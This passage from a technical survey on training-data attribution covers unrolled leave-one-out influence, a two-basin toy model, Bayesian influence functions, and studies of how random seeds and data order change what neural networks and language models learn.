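If order matters, the effect of an example depends on when it appeared. The first section described a test that takes this into account by deleting the example and holding the rest of the run fixed. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, introduced the idea, and Wang and colleagues call their version trajectory-specific leave-one-out. Suppose the example $z_m$ appears at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, and let $\theta'_T$ be the final parameters after deleting it from that step. Its score is

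$$f(z_q,\theta'_T)-f(z_q,\theta_T).$$

Unrolled differentiation estimates this score from the original run, without any retraining. Deleting the example removes its push, so just after step $s$ the two runs differ by

$$\theta'_{s+1}-\theta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s).$$

From then on both runs use the same batches, but at slightly different parameters. At step $k$ their gradients differ by about $H_k(\theta'_k-\theta_k)$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of that step's batch. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by $I-\eta_kH_k$:

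$$\theta'_{k+1}-\theta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta_kH_k)(\theta'_k-\theta_k).$$

Applying this at every remaining step, and multiplying by the slope of the behaviour at the end, gives the unrolled formula:

$$f(z_q,\theta'_T)-f(z_q,\theta_T)\approx\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla f(z_q,\theta_T)^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_s).$$

The product describes how the rest of training changed the example's push. As in the previous section, the push shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards and stays the same in flat directions. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor is above 1 and the push grows. With a factor of 1.05 per step, it is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. The factors are matrices that generally don't commute, so the order of the later batches also affects how much of the push remains.

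Hara and colleagues evaluate the formula by going backwards through the run, which requires saving the batch, learning rate and parameters at every step. They start with the slope of the behaviour at the end of training and multiply it by one factor at a time, so they never have to write out a whole Hessian.

Later data can make an early example redundant. Wang and colleagues use a Gauss-Newton approximation to rewrite the product as a sum over later examples, in which each one reduces the early example's effect according to how similar the two examples' gradients are. In their illustration, a document about quantum computing keeps its influence only if few similar documents follow. They distinguish this from forgetting, because the model may retain everything it learned about quantum computing but would have learned it without the first document.

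The formula also has an error, because the Hessian changes as the two runs move apart. For strongly convex losses, Hara and colleagues give a fixed bound on the error. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run, although the error may still be large. They assume that both the learning rate and the curvature decline on a set schedule. Under this schedule, the sum of the learning rates never exceeds a constant, however long training lasts, which restricts how far the parameters can move.

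### Why identical examples get identical scores

The influence function assigns identical documents the same influence regardless of when they appeared in training, because it uses only their gradient at the final parameters and a shared Hessian. In the unrolled formula, both the gradient and the product depend on the step at which a document appeared.

Wang and colleagues show that the influence function, which ignores when an example appeared, equals the example's average unrolled effect over all possible positions. This assumes that the example is equally likely to appear at any step and, unrealistically, that the learning rate, the parameters and the Hessian stay the same throughout. With one parameter, curvature $h$ and a learning rate of $\eta$, a push with $j$ steps still to go shrinks to $(1-\eta h)^j$ of its size. Over a long run, these fractions add up to about $1/(\eta h)$, and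 this sum is the source of the inverse Hessian in the influence function. The table shows a run of 1,000 steps with $\eta h=0.1$.

| Steps remaining after the example | Fraction of its push that survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.00003 |
| Average over all 1,000 positions | 0.01 |

The influence function would use 0.01 for every copy, which is 100 times too small for a copy in the last step and nearly 400 times too large for a copy 100 steps earlier. The theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues needs weaker assumptions, but it too relies on random batches.

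When a document appears in training can matter even if the query is an exact copy of it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia text and used a copy of a training passage about a military video game as their query. After the first pass, their unrolled method ranked a passage on the history of war above the matching passage. It ranked the matching passage first after the second and third passes. They attribute the early result to the matching passage's position in the first pass, during a period when examples had little lasting influence.

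### A run that could end in either of two basins

The errors in that table come from averaging over dates, and following the run corrects them. But some early causes are missing even from an exact derivative through the run. A model with one parameter and 1,000 training examples is enough to show this.

Suppose 999 of the examples have the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which has minima at +1 and −1 and a ridge between them at 0. The remaining example, $z$, has the loss $-\theta$, whose gradient is always −1. Training starts at $\theta=-0.05$, just to the left of the ridge. The first step uses $z$ alone with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves $\theta$ to $-0.05+0.1=0.05$, just to the right of the ridge. All later steps use the other examples, with the same learning rate, and take $\theta$ to +1. If $z$ is deleted, the first step does nothing, $\theta$ stays at −0.05, and the other examples take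 it to −1, a change of −2 in the final result.

The influence function starts from $\theta=1$. The 999 examples each have a curvature of $3\theta^2-1=2$ there and $z$ has none, so the average is 1.998. The predicted effect of removing $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{1}{1.998}\times(-1)\approx-0.0005.$$

This estimate correctly describes the basin around +1, where the average loss is lowest at about 1.0005 with $z$ in the data and at 1 without it. It reflects the model's sensitivity to $z$ well, but it is about 4,000 times smaller than $z$'s contribution.

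The derivative through the run follows the actual training history. Each later step multiplies the gap by $1-0.1(3\theta^2-1)$, which is about 1.1 near the ridge, where the loss curves downwards, and 0.8 near +1. The table compares the resulting prediction with the true effect of removing $z$ at several points in the run.

| Steps after $z$ | $\theta$ with $z$ | $\theta$ without $z$ | True change | Change predicted by the derivative |
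|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 0.32 | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| 28 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.19 | −0.81 |
| 50 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.98 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −0.0000005 |

The prediction is good for the first 20 steps, then peaks and falls towards zero as the true effect approaches −2. The arithmetic is correct, because a slightly weaker $z$ would have left $\theta$ slightly closer to the ridge and the run would still have ended at +1. If $z$ has weight $w$, the first step ends at $-0.05+0.1w$, which is to the right of the ridge when $w$ is above 0.5. The final result is +1 for every weight above 0.5 and −1 for every weight below it, so its slope at the actual weight of 1 is zero.

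So the influence function fails because it uses only the end of the run. The derivative fails because it measures the effect of only a small change in weight, and the jump from one basin to the other happens halfway between full weight and removal.

A better formula applied to the final parameters could not solve this. Suppose the run had started at +0.05 instead. The step on $z$ would have moved the parameter to 0.15, and it would have ended at +1 with or without $z$. The data, the training recipe and the final parameter are the same in both runs, but removing $z$ changes the result by −2 in the original run and has no effect in this one. Any method that uses only the finished model must give $z$ the same score in both. A real network's parameters might retain some evidence of the training path in directions where the loss is flat, but the investigator would have to know how to interpret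 it.

The example proves that an early cause can disappear in this way, but it does not show that this is common, since it requires a run that starts very close to the ridge. The derivative was large and nearly correct while the run was still leaving the ridge, so an investigator with checkpoints from that period could have found the cause. Similar checkpoints may help find such causes in other runs.

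### Influence within and between phases

Measuring influence at intermediate checkpoints is awkward with the ordinary formula, which assumes a minimum. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a formula that doesn't need one. They replace the single finished model with a probability distribution over parameters, in which parameters with a lower total loss are more probable. The influence of an example is the rate at which the average of an output $\phi$ changes as the example's weight rises, and this equals a covariance:

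$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i,\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,\phi(\theta)\big).$$

When the output is the loss on a query, giving the training example more weight lowers that loss if parameters with high loss on the example also tend to have high loss on the query.

To apply this to one checkpoint, Kreer and colleagues add a penalty on distance from it and sample nearby parameters using gradient descent with added noise. The leading term of the result is the damped influence function, so this local version generalises the older method. It needs no Hessian, but the strength of the penalty partly defines what the method measures, and nobody has a rigorous way to choose it. The usual guarantees for the sampling procedure also may not hold for neural networks.

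Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use this covariance to explain why influence should change during training. Suppose the distribution is concentrated in two separate regions, or phases, $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. Write $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ for the losses on two examples and $\mu$ for an average loss within a phase. Then

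$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\pi_U\mathrm{Cov}_U(\ell_i,\ell_j)+\pi_V\mathrm{Cov}_V(\ell_i,\ell_j)}_{\text{within-phase}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between-phase}}.$$

Within-phase influence comes from small movements inside one region, while between-phase influence comes from changes in how likely each region is. This second kind of influence is greatest when the two regions are equally likely and when their losses on both examples differ most.

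In the two-basin model, only $z$ distinguishes the basins, with a loss of −1 in one and +1 in the other, so their probabilities are in the ratio $e^2$ to 1, or about 88 and 12 per cent. As the weight of $z$ rises, movement within the basins raises the average $\theta$ at a rate of 0.0005, which is what the influence function computes. The shift in probability between the basins raises it at a rate of $0.88\times0.12\times2\times2\approx0.42$, so nearly all of the influence is between phases. The local version, centred on +1 with a strong enough penalty, would miss this part. Even the full distribution ignores the order of the data, so it would give $z$ the same influence if $z$ had come last, too late to change the basin.

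The reason to expect phases in the first place comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Hessians have flat directions. In this theory, a phase with average loss $L$ and complexity $\lambda$ has a cost of roughly

$$nL+\lambda\log n$$

after $n$ examples, and the phase with the lowest cost dominates. Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher than a complex one, and a complexity that is lower by 5. The simple solution wins at first, because its savings on complexity outweigh its extra loss. The complex one takes over at about 4,200 examples. Lee and colleagues predict that an example's influence may peak or change sign around such a transition. They acknowledge that the theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and that its link to gradient descent is still missing.

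### An example that helps and then harms

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network that learned the features of eight living things, such as a dog, a cat and a sparrow. The network had two linear layers, so they could work out much of its learning exactly. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species from one another.

The influence of "dog" on "sparrow" reversed during training. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", because both are animals. When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". The Bayesian calculation, an exact derivation and retraining without "dog" all showed this reversal. The Bayesian calculation's agreement is weaker evidence, because the plotted version used the settings that best matched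 retraining. Damped influence functions, the older formula, had a similar pattern at successive checkpoints, so they can also detect the reversal if the checkpoints were saved.

In another test, they removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different times, and then restored it. The effect on "cat" depended strongly on the timing. Removing "dog" around pass 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, as expected from the order in which the network learned the distinctions.

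This is direct evidence that timing matters for learning, but not that brief events have lasting effects. Lee and colleagues added up the difference in loss only during each 100-pass window and did not measure it at the end of training. In theory, this network ends up with the same mapping once it has learned all the data, so most of these differences probably disappeared.

Reversals also create a problem for methods that add up an example's effects over a whole run. If "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow" by 0.3 early and raises it by 0.3 later, its total is zero. That total may be correct for the finished model, but it hides both effects on how the model developed.

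### Timing and induction in language models

Lee and colleagues studied how tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, influence one another during training. They used checkpoints from the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. It has 14 million parameters. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

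They focused mainly on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "A B" has occurred once and "A" comes up again, the model predicts "B". Influence between tokens in such patterns began to build at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research had found a similar rise and fall in the model's induction circuit. To see the beginning in more detail, they trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. Influence between repeated tokens jumped as the attention heads responsible for induction formed, while influence between other tokens barely changed. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the jump, so the jump was a sign that the circuit was already forming.

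In their most informative experiment, they trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and, in separate runs, multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single window of 500 steps. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order.

| Window with extra weight on induction tokens | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before about step 2,000 | Delayed, or no stable heads formed |
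| Steps 2,000 to 2,500 | Similar to the run with no extra weight |
| Steps 4,000 to 4,500 and 5,000 to 5,500 | Formed much sooner |

The heads formed at around step 7,000 without the intervention and as early as step 5,000 when it was well timed. Extra weight on relevant material at the wrong time delayed the ability it was meant to teach. These effects continued well beyond the 500-step window, which makes this better evidence for a lasting early cause than the test with "dog". The evidence still comes from one small model with one set of starting parameters and one data order. An influence function computed at the end of training would not account for when each window occurred. If two of these runs finished with similar parameters, it would also produce similar explanations for them.

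### Three periods of influence in Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues measured how much each batch influenced the final model in a larger run. They trained Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, on 1 per cent of a public text collection called the Pile. Using an approximation to the unrolled formula, they estimated each batch's influence on the final model's loss on other text from the Pile. The results fell into three periods:

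- In a very short period at the start, influence was exceptionally high.
- In a much longer period after that, influence was low.
- In the last period, influence rose gradually, and the latest batches had the most.

Their explanation follows from the product in the formula. The first gradients are very large and the later ones much smaller, so later training doesn't completely erase the effects of the first. Gradients in the middle of the run are about as large as those near the end, but their effects fade over many more steps, because the last batches have hardly any steps after them.

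They then tested whether selecting data matters more in some periods of training than in others. In the selection periods, they sampled twice as many examples as they needed and kept the half whose gradients best matched the gradient of a validation batch. At other times they chose examples at random. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting throughout. Selecting again after step 20,000 raised this to 96 per cent. The experiment measured the performance of trained models, so it supports the estimated pattern without relying on the unrolled formula.

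The pattern also appeared when they trained GPT-2 from scratch, but the late rise disappeared when they continued training an already trained GPT-2 on the Pile. The result also depends on the measure. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored each training example by how far it moved the parameters towards their final values. In Pythia-1.4B, the average score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, not at the start. Across 18 versions of Pythia, literary text tended to score better early in training, and text on science and technology tended to score better later.

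Distance to the final parameters can't identify a decisive example either. In the two-basin model, $z$ reduces the squared distance to +1 by 0.20 when the run starts at −0.05 and by 0.18 when it starts at +0.05. These reductions are almost the same, although $z$ decided the outcome only in the first case.

High average influence at the start of training doesn't show that a model's behaviour is fixed then. In the selection experiment, about half of the improvement depended on choices made after the first 2,000 steps. The experiment also measured average loss on general text, which is little evidence of whether a particular behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, was already settled. The early peak also overstates the batches' actual effects, because Wang and colleagues divided each batch's influence by its learning rate, which was climbing from a low value during those 2,000 steps.

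Low influence early in training also does not show that behaviour is still undetermined at that point. In the same kind of graph for the two-basin run, an example like $z$ would have a first-order effect of 0.1 on the final parameter in the last step and practically none in the first, even though the first step determined which basin the run would end in.

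## How different are models trained from the same recipe with different seeds?

In the previous section's two-basin model, one example could decide the outcome only if training started very close to the ridge. Researchers can test whether real networks are that sensitive by running the same recipe with several seeds and comparing the results. The final parameters nearly always differ, but average scores on test data similar to the training data usually differ very little. Two runs with the same average score may still behave completely differently on inputs unlike the training data.

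### Distance and loss barriers

Two sets of parameters can be far apart and still produce the same behaviour. The earlier model that outputs $a+b$ ended at (0.5, 0.5) from one start and at (1.5, −0.5) from another. These endpoints are 1.41 apart, but their outputs are identical. A more informative measure is the loss barrier, the rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

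$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\ \ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta'),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. The barrier between those two endpoints is zero, because $a+b=1$ all along the line. Between the endpoints +1 and −1 of the two-basin model it is about 0.25, the height of the ridge. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero, and usually treat them as lying in the same basin.

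In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much data order matters from different points in training. They made two copies of a network at a given point, trained them with different data orders and different random image alterations, and measured the barrier between the trained networks. Copies made at the very start tended to end up with a barrier between them, while copies made after an early unstable period did not.

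Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, because the units in a layer have no fixed order. For example, a network with two units that computes $\max(0,w_1x)+\max(0,w_2x)$ outputs the absolute value of $x$ with weights (1, −1) and also with weights (−1, 1). Halfway between these settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the output is always zero, so the barrier is large. Swapping the units of one network removes it. Permutation matching generalizes this fix. An algorithm searches for the reordering of one network's units that brings its parameters closest to the other's, and researchers then measure the barrier again.

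### One changed weight

Changing the data order disturbs every step of a run, so it can't show how small a disturbance is enough to make two runs diverge. To test this, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed one copy slightly. Both copies then continued with the same batches and random choices, so the slight change was the only difference between them. The main tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

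Kwok and colleagues found that changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their initial size at the start of training led to a large barrier at the end. Changing a single weight was enough. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through training, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10 per cent of the initial scale produced any barrier.

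They measured the divergence between copies in four ways:

- the straight-line distance between the parameters,
- the loss barrier,
- the barrier after permutation matching,
- the difference between the networks' internal activations on the same images.

Permutation matching did not lower the barriers at all. This could mean that the copies had learned different functions, or that the algorithm had missed a better reordering. Kwok and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the same kind of matching does lower barriers somewhat between networks with unrelated starting parameters. Copies with higher barriers between them also had less similar activations, which supports this explanation. But all the copies reached similar accuracy, so any difference in function lies in how they treat some images, not in their overall quality.

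The recipe also affects this sensitivity. Larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but changes at the start of training still led to barriers even when the last two were combined. Pretrained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger than untrained ones did. But more pretraining did not always help. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT on two tests of sentence understanding, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They saw a similar effect on maths problems in OLMo, a language model with billions of parameters.

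Image classifier copies that ended further apart had higher barriers between them, but for the fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier height had little or no correlation. An investigator therefore can't infer from distance alone that two language models are in different basins.

These results make the two-basin model look less contrived. At the start of training, a real network may be close to many ridges between basins, so that almost any small change affects where it ends up.

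### Average scores and individual answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated language model runs. It added 45 runs to the Pythia family, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed set both the starting parameters and the composition of the batches. Every run used the same documents, but the software shuffled them before packing them into sequences, so the sequences differed too.

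Training was largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, went through similar phases at similar times, and encoded information about grammar and meaning in similar ways. Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were outliers, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss. Their parameter statistics began to look unusual well before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from such statistics, so in practice they could not detect outliers early.

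The individual answers were less stable than the averages. Van der Wal and colleagues compared seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. It ended at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong answers at that stage.

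*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with five seeds at each size. These probabilities became more similar between about steps 16 and 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They diverged until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The loss fell throughout, so two runs can both improve while becoming less alike, because each may learn to use context in a different way.

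Runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest model ended about as far apart as they had begun. The runs converged best on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. The sample was small, at 4,662 tokens, but the result matters for explaining unusual outputs. Average loss depends mostly on common words, on which the seeds agree.

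Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested whether the remaining differences in average score reflect real differences in quality. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that the seeds that did well on one half did hardly better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points.

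The explanation is that the errors are nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of the runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong and there are $n$ images, independent errors imply that the variance of the test error is

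$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy on unlimited fresh data would be only 0.033 points, so the seeds with higher test accuracy had mostly done better by chance on those particular test images.

This holds only for runs that train long enough. After four passes through the data instead of 64, the estimated standard deviation on fresh data was 0.52 points, so some of those networks really were better than others. Fine-tuning can be unstable as well. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the estimate was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

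Path dependence in a fully trained classifier is therefore low for overall accuracy but high for borderline images. The training data can't fully explain why one particular network recognised the first of those two images, because nearly two thirds of the networks trained on the same data got it wrong.

In newer studies of larger language models, scores on narrow tests again vary more between seeds than broad averages do. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a recipe that trains a model on an artificial language of nested brackets before ordinary text. It compared three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, changing both the starting parameters and the data order. Without the bracket phase, the average score across a range of tasks varied by only 0.5 points between seeds, while the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. The bracket phase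 raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every seed, but its effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that in smaller models even the main benefit varied a great deal across three runs of the same set-up. Comparing one run with an early training phase to one run without it could therefore easily give the wrong impression of what the phase did.

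### Same score, different rule

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on data from that source. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They then tested the runs on pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

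All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting values of the small added layer that gives the verdict and in the order of the fine-tuning data. Some runs learned to use sentence structure, while others relied on word overlap between the two sentences. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that these two groups lie in separate basins. In this case, a loss barrier did mark a difference in how the models generalise.

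In McCoy and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the swapped sentences varied widely. In other tasks, the results fall into two separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The bird that can sing is asleep" should become "Is the bird that can sing asleep?", which requires moving the main verb. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would begin with "Can" instead. The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, and only the test sentences distinguished between them.

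When 90 per cent of the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the 80 six-layer models, each trained with a different seed, scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. Even when all of those sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned the wrong one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently. The larger models therefore each followed a rule more consistently, but could differ more sharply from one seed to another.

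Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic. They trained models with 200 seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, one group of seeds succeeded and another failed. The share of successful seeds rose fairly smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model per size might see a sudden jump if a failed run was followed by a successful one.

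Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, an open family of models, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, but a model that doesn't use the answer format scores close to 0.

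| Model size | Share of MMLU questions in the data | Scores across 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5 per cent | Mostly near 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 10 per cent | One group near 0, another at 25 per cent or above |
| 0.5 billion | More than 20 per cent | All around 25 per cent or above |
| 1.5 billion | 10 per cent | All around 25 per cent or above |

A pass mark can split models into two groups even when their underlying skill varies smoothly, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the right answers, and the two groups remained. The distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak and did not reveal the split. The MMLU experiment is only a partial stand-in for different pretraining seeds, because the models shared most of their starting parameters. It also shows that more relevant data or a larger model can eliminate the split.

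Counterfactual explanations based on averages are a problem when runs fall into two groups of outcomes. Suppose removing some documents lowered the share of runs that learn the correct question rule from 80 to 60 per cent. The average score would fall by 20 points, but no single model's score would change by that amount, because each run would still score either 0 or 100.

Not every behaviour varies in this way. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to tell whether two objects were identical. In their best configuration, four of five seeds transferred the skill almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of objects and one did much worse. In the second best, two of five did much worse. No other configuration split like this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on a 35-billion-parameter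 model fine-tuned with three seeds to reason in Greek. All three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Overall, the seed made more difference than any change to the data or recipe that the study tested.

### Differences that appear only after fine-tuning

Differences between pretraining runs can also appear only after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained a small transformer with 278 seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code names, so the models had to infer the geography. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the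 Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Most runs, 216 of the 278, did no better than simple baselines. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the choice of pretrained model accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. Choosing models by their pretraining loss hardly helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

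The difference came from how each model represented the cities internally. Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activations of a good one, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28 and 27 per cent. Training the poor models to copy the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7 per cent, even though their predictions became more similar. The improvement was only partial, and nobody has found a simple measurement of the representation that reliably identifies the good models.

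A weaker version of the effect appears in the public Pythia models. Ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter model were taught which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. They were then asked which country a person lived in, using only people for whom they had never had to combine the two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across seeds. Copying deep-layer activations from a strong seed raised the weakest seed's accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent, while holding the model to its own earlier activations raised it to 26 per cent.

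In these experiments, the cause of the later difference was already in the pretrained parameters. But investigators usually compute influence scores on the loss on ordinary text, which was nearly the same in good and bad models. They would have to know which later behaviour to measure instead.

### Starting parameters and data order

The meaning of "different seeds" depends on which random choices the seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of images and text with three seeds, but the software used the seed only for the starting parameters and other random choices inside the model. All three runs processed the data in the same order, so the reported spread does not include any effect of reshuffling.

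| What differs between runs | Studies |
|---|---|
| Starting parameters, with the data order fixed | *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*; one test by Jordan |
| Data order, with the starting parameters fixed | Frankle and colleagues, who also varied image alterations; one test by Jordan |
| Both | van der Wal and colleagues; McCoy and colleagues, for the added layer only; the 278 runs of Yang and Park |
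| Neither, apart from one small change | Kwok and colleagues; one test by Jordan |

Jordan used separate seeds for the starting parameters, the data order and the random image alterations. In short runs, varying only one of them produced less variance than varying all three. After 64 passes through the data, the difference had disappeared. Varying only the starting parameters gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying everything gave 0.160. Varying only the data order, or only the image alterations, had about the same effect. The variance in these longer runs therefore can't be divided into shares, such as half from the starting parameters and half from the data order.

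Yang and Park reached a compatible result in their model of cities. They took ten seeds, paired each seed's starting parameters with the data orders of the other nine, and trained all 90 new combinations in full. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting parameters did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting parameters. The best seed's starting parameters averaged only 15 per cent with other orders. Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction between starting parameters and data order, but with one run per combination, the results would look much the same if each were an independent random draw. About 16 per cent of the new combinations beat the baselines, compared with 22 per cent of the original 278 runs.

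The starting parameters can nevertheless leave a lasting trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint, a pattern of biases that a language model has before any training and that differs from seed to seed. Models kept their fingerprints through training, and the fingerprints of two models trained on identical data in the same order did not converge. An investigator may therefore be able to tell which starting parameters a finished model came from, but this doesn't show that those parameters caused any particular behaviour.

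Jordan's smallest intervention matters most directly for counterfactual explanations. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and kept every seed the same. After 128 passes through the data, the resulting network disagreed with the original on 5.14 per cent of test images, nearly the same as the 5.19 per cent for two runs with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect.

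Deleting one example from the first batch also changes that batch, so in a run like Jordan's it would probably alter about as many predictions as a new seed would. Leave-one-out retraining with everything else held fixed would correctly measure the deletion's effect in that run, but most of that effect would have little to do with the example's content. Isolating the part that depends on content would require averaging over many seeds.

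## Does the order of the data change what a model learns?

Reshuffling the data hardly changed the average accuracy of the previous section's image classifiers. But a random shuffle won't put all the easy examples first or fill the early steps with damaged ones. Other researchers have arranged the data deliberately. Some change only the order of the examples, some use a curriculum that changes the mix of material during training, and others start with a temporary defect, such as blurred images, and then remove it.

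An effect seen partway through training may not last. If a model reaches 60 per cent accuracy after 1,000 steps with one data order and after 2,000 with another, but ends at 70 per cent with both, the order changed only the speed of learning. The final model is path dependent only if a difference remains at the end. Even then, the difference may only reflect what the model saw last. A model trained on computer code last will usually be better at code, and a little more mixed training might remove that advantage. Experiments therefore give better evidence of a lasting effect if every run ends on the same data.

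### Four orders of the same sums

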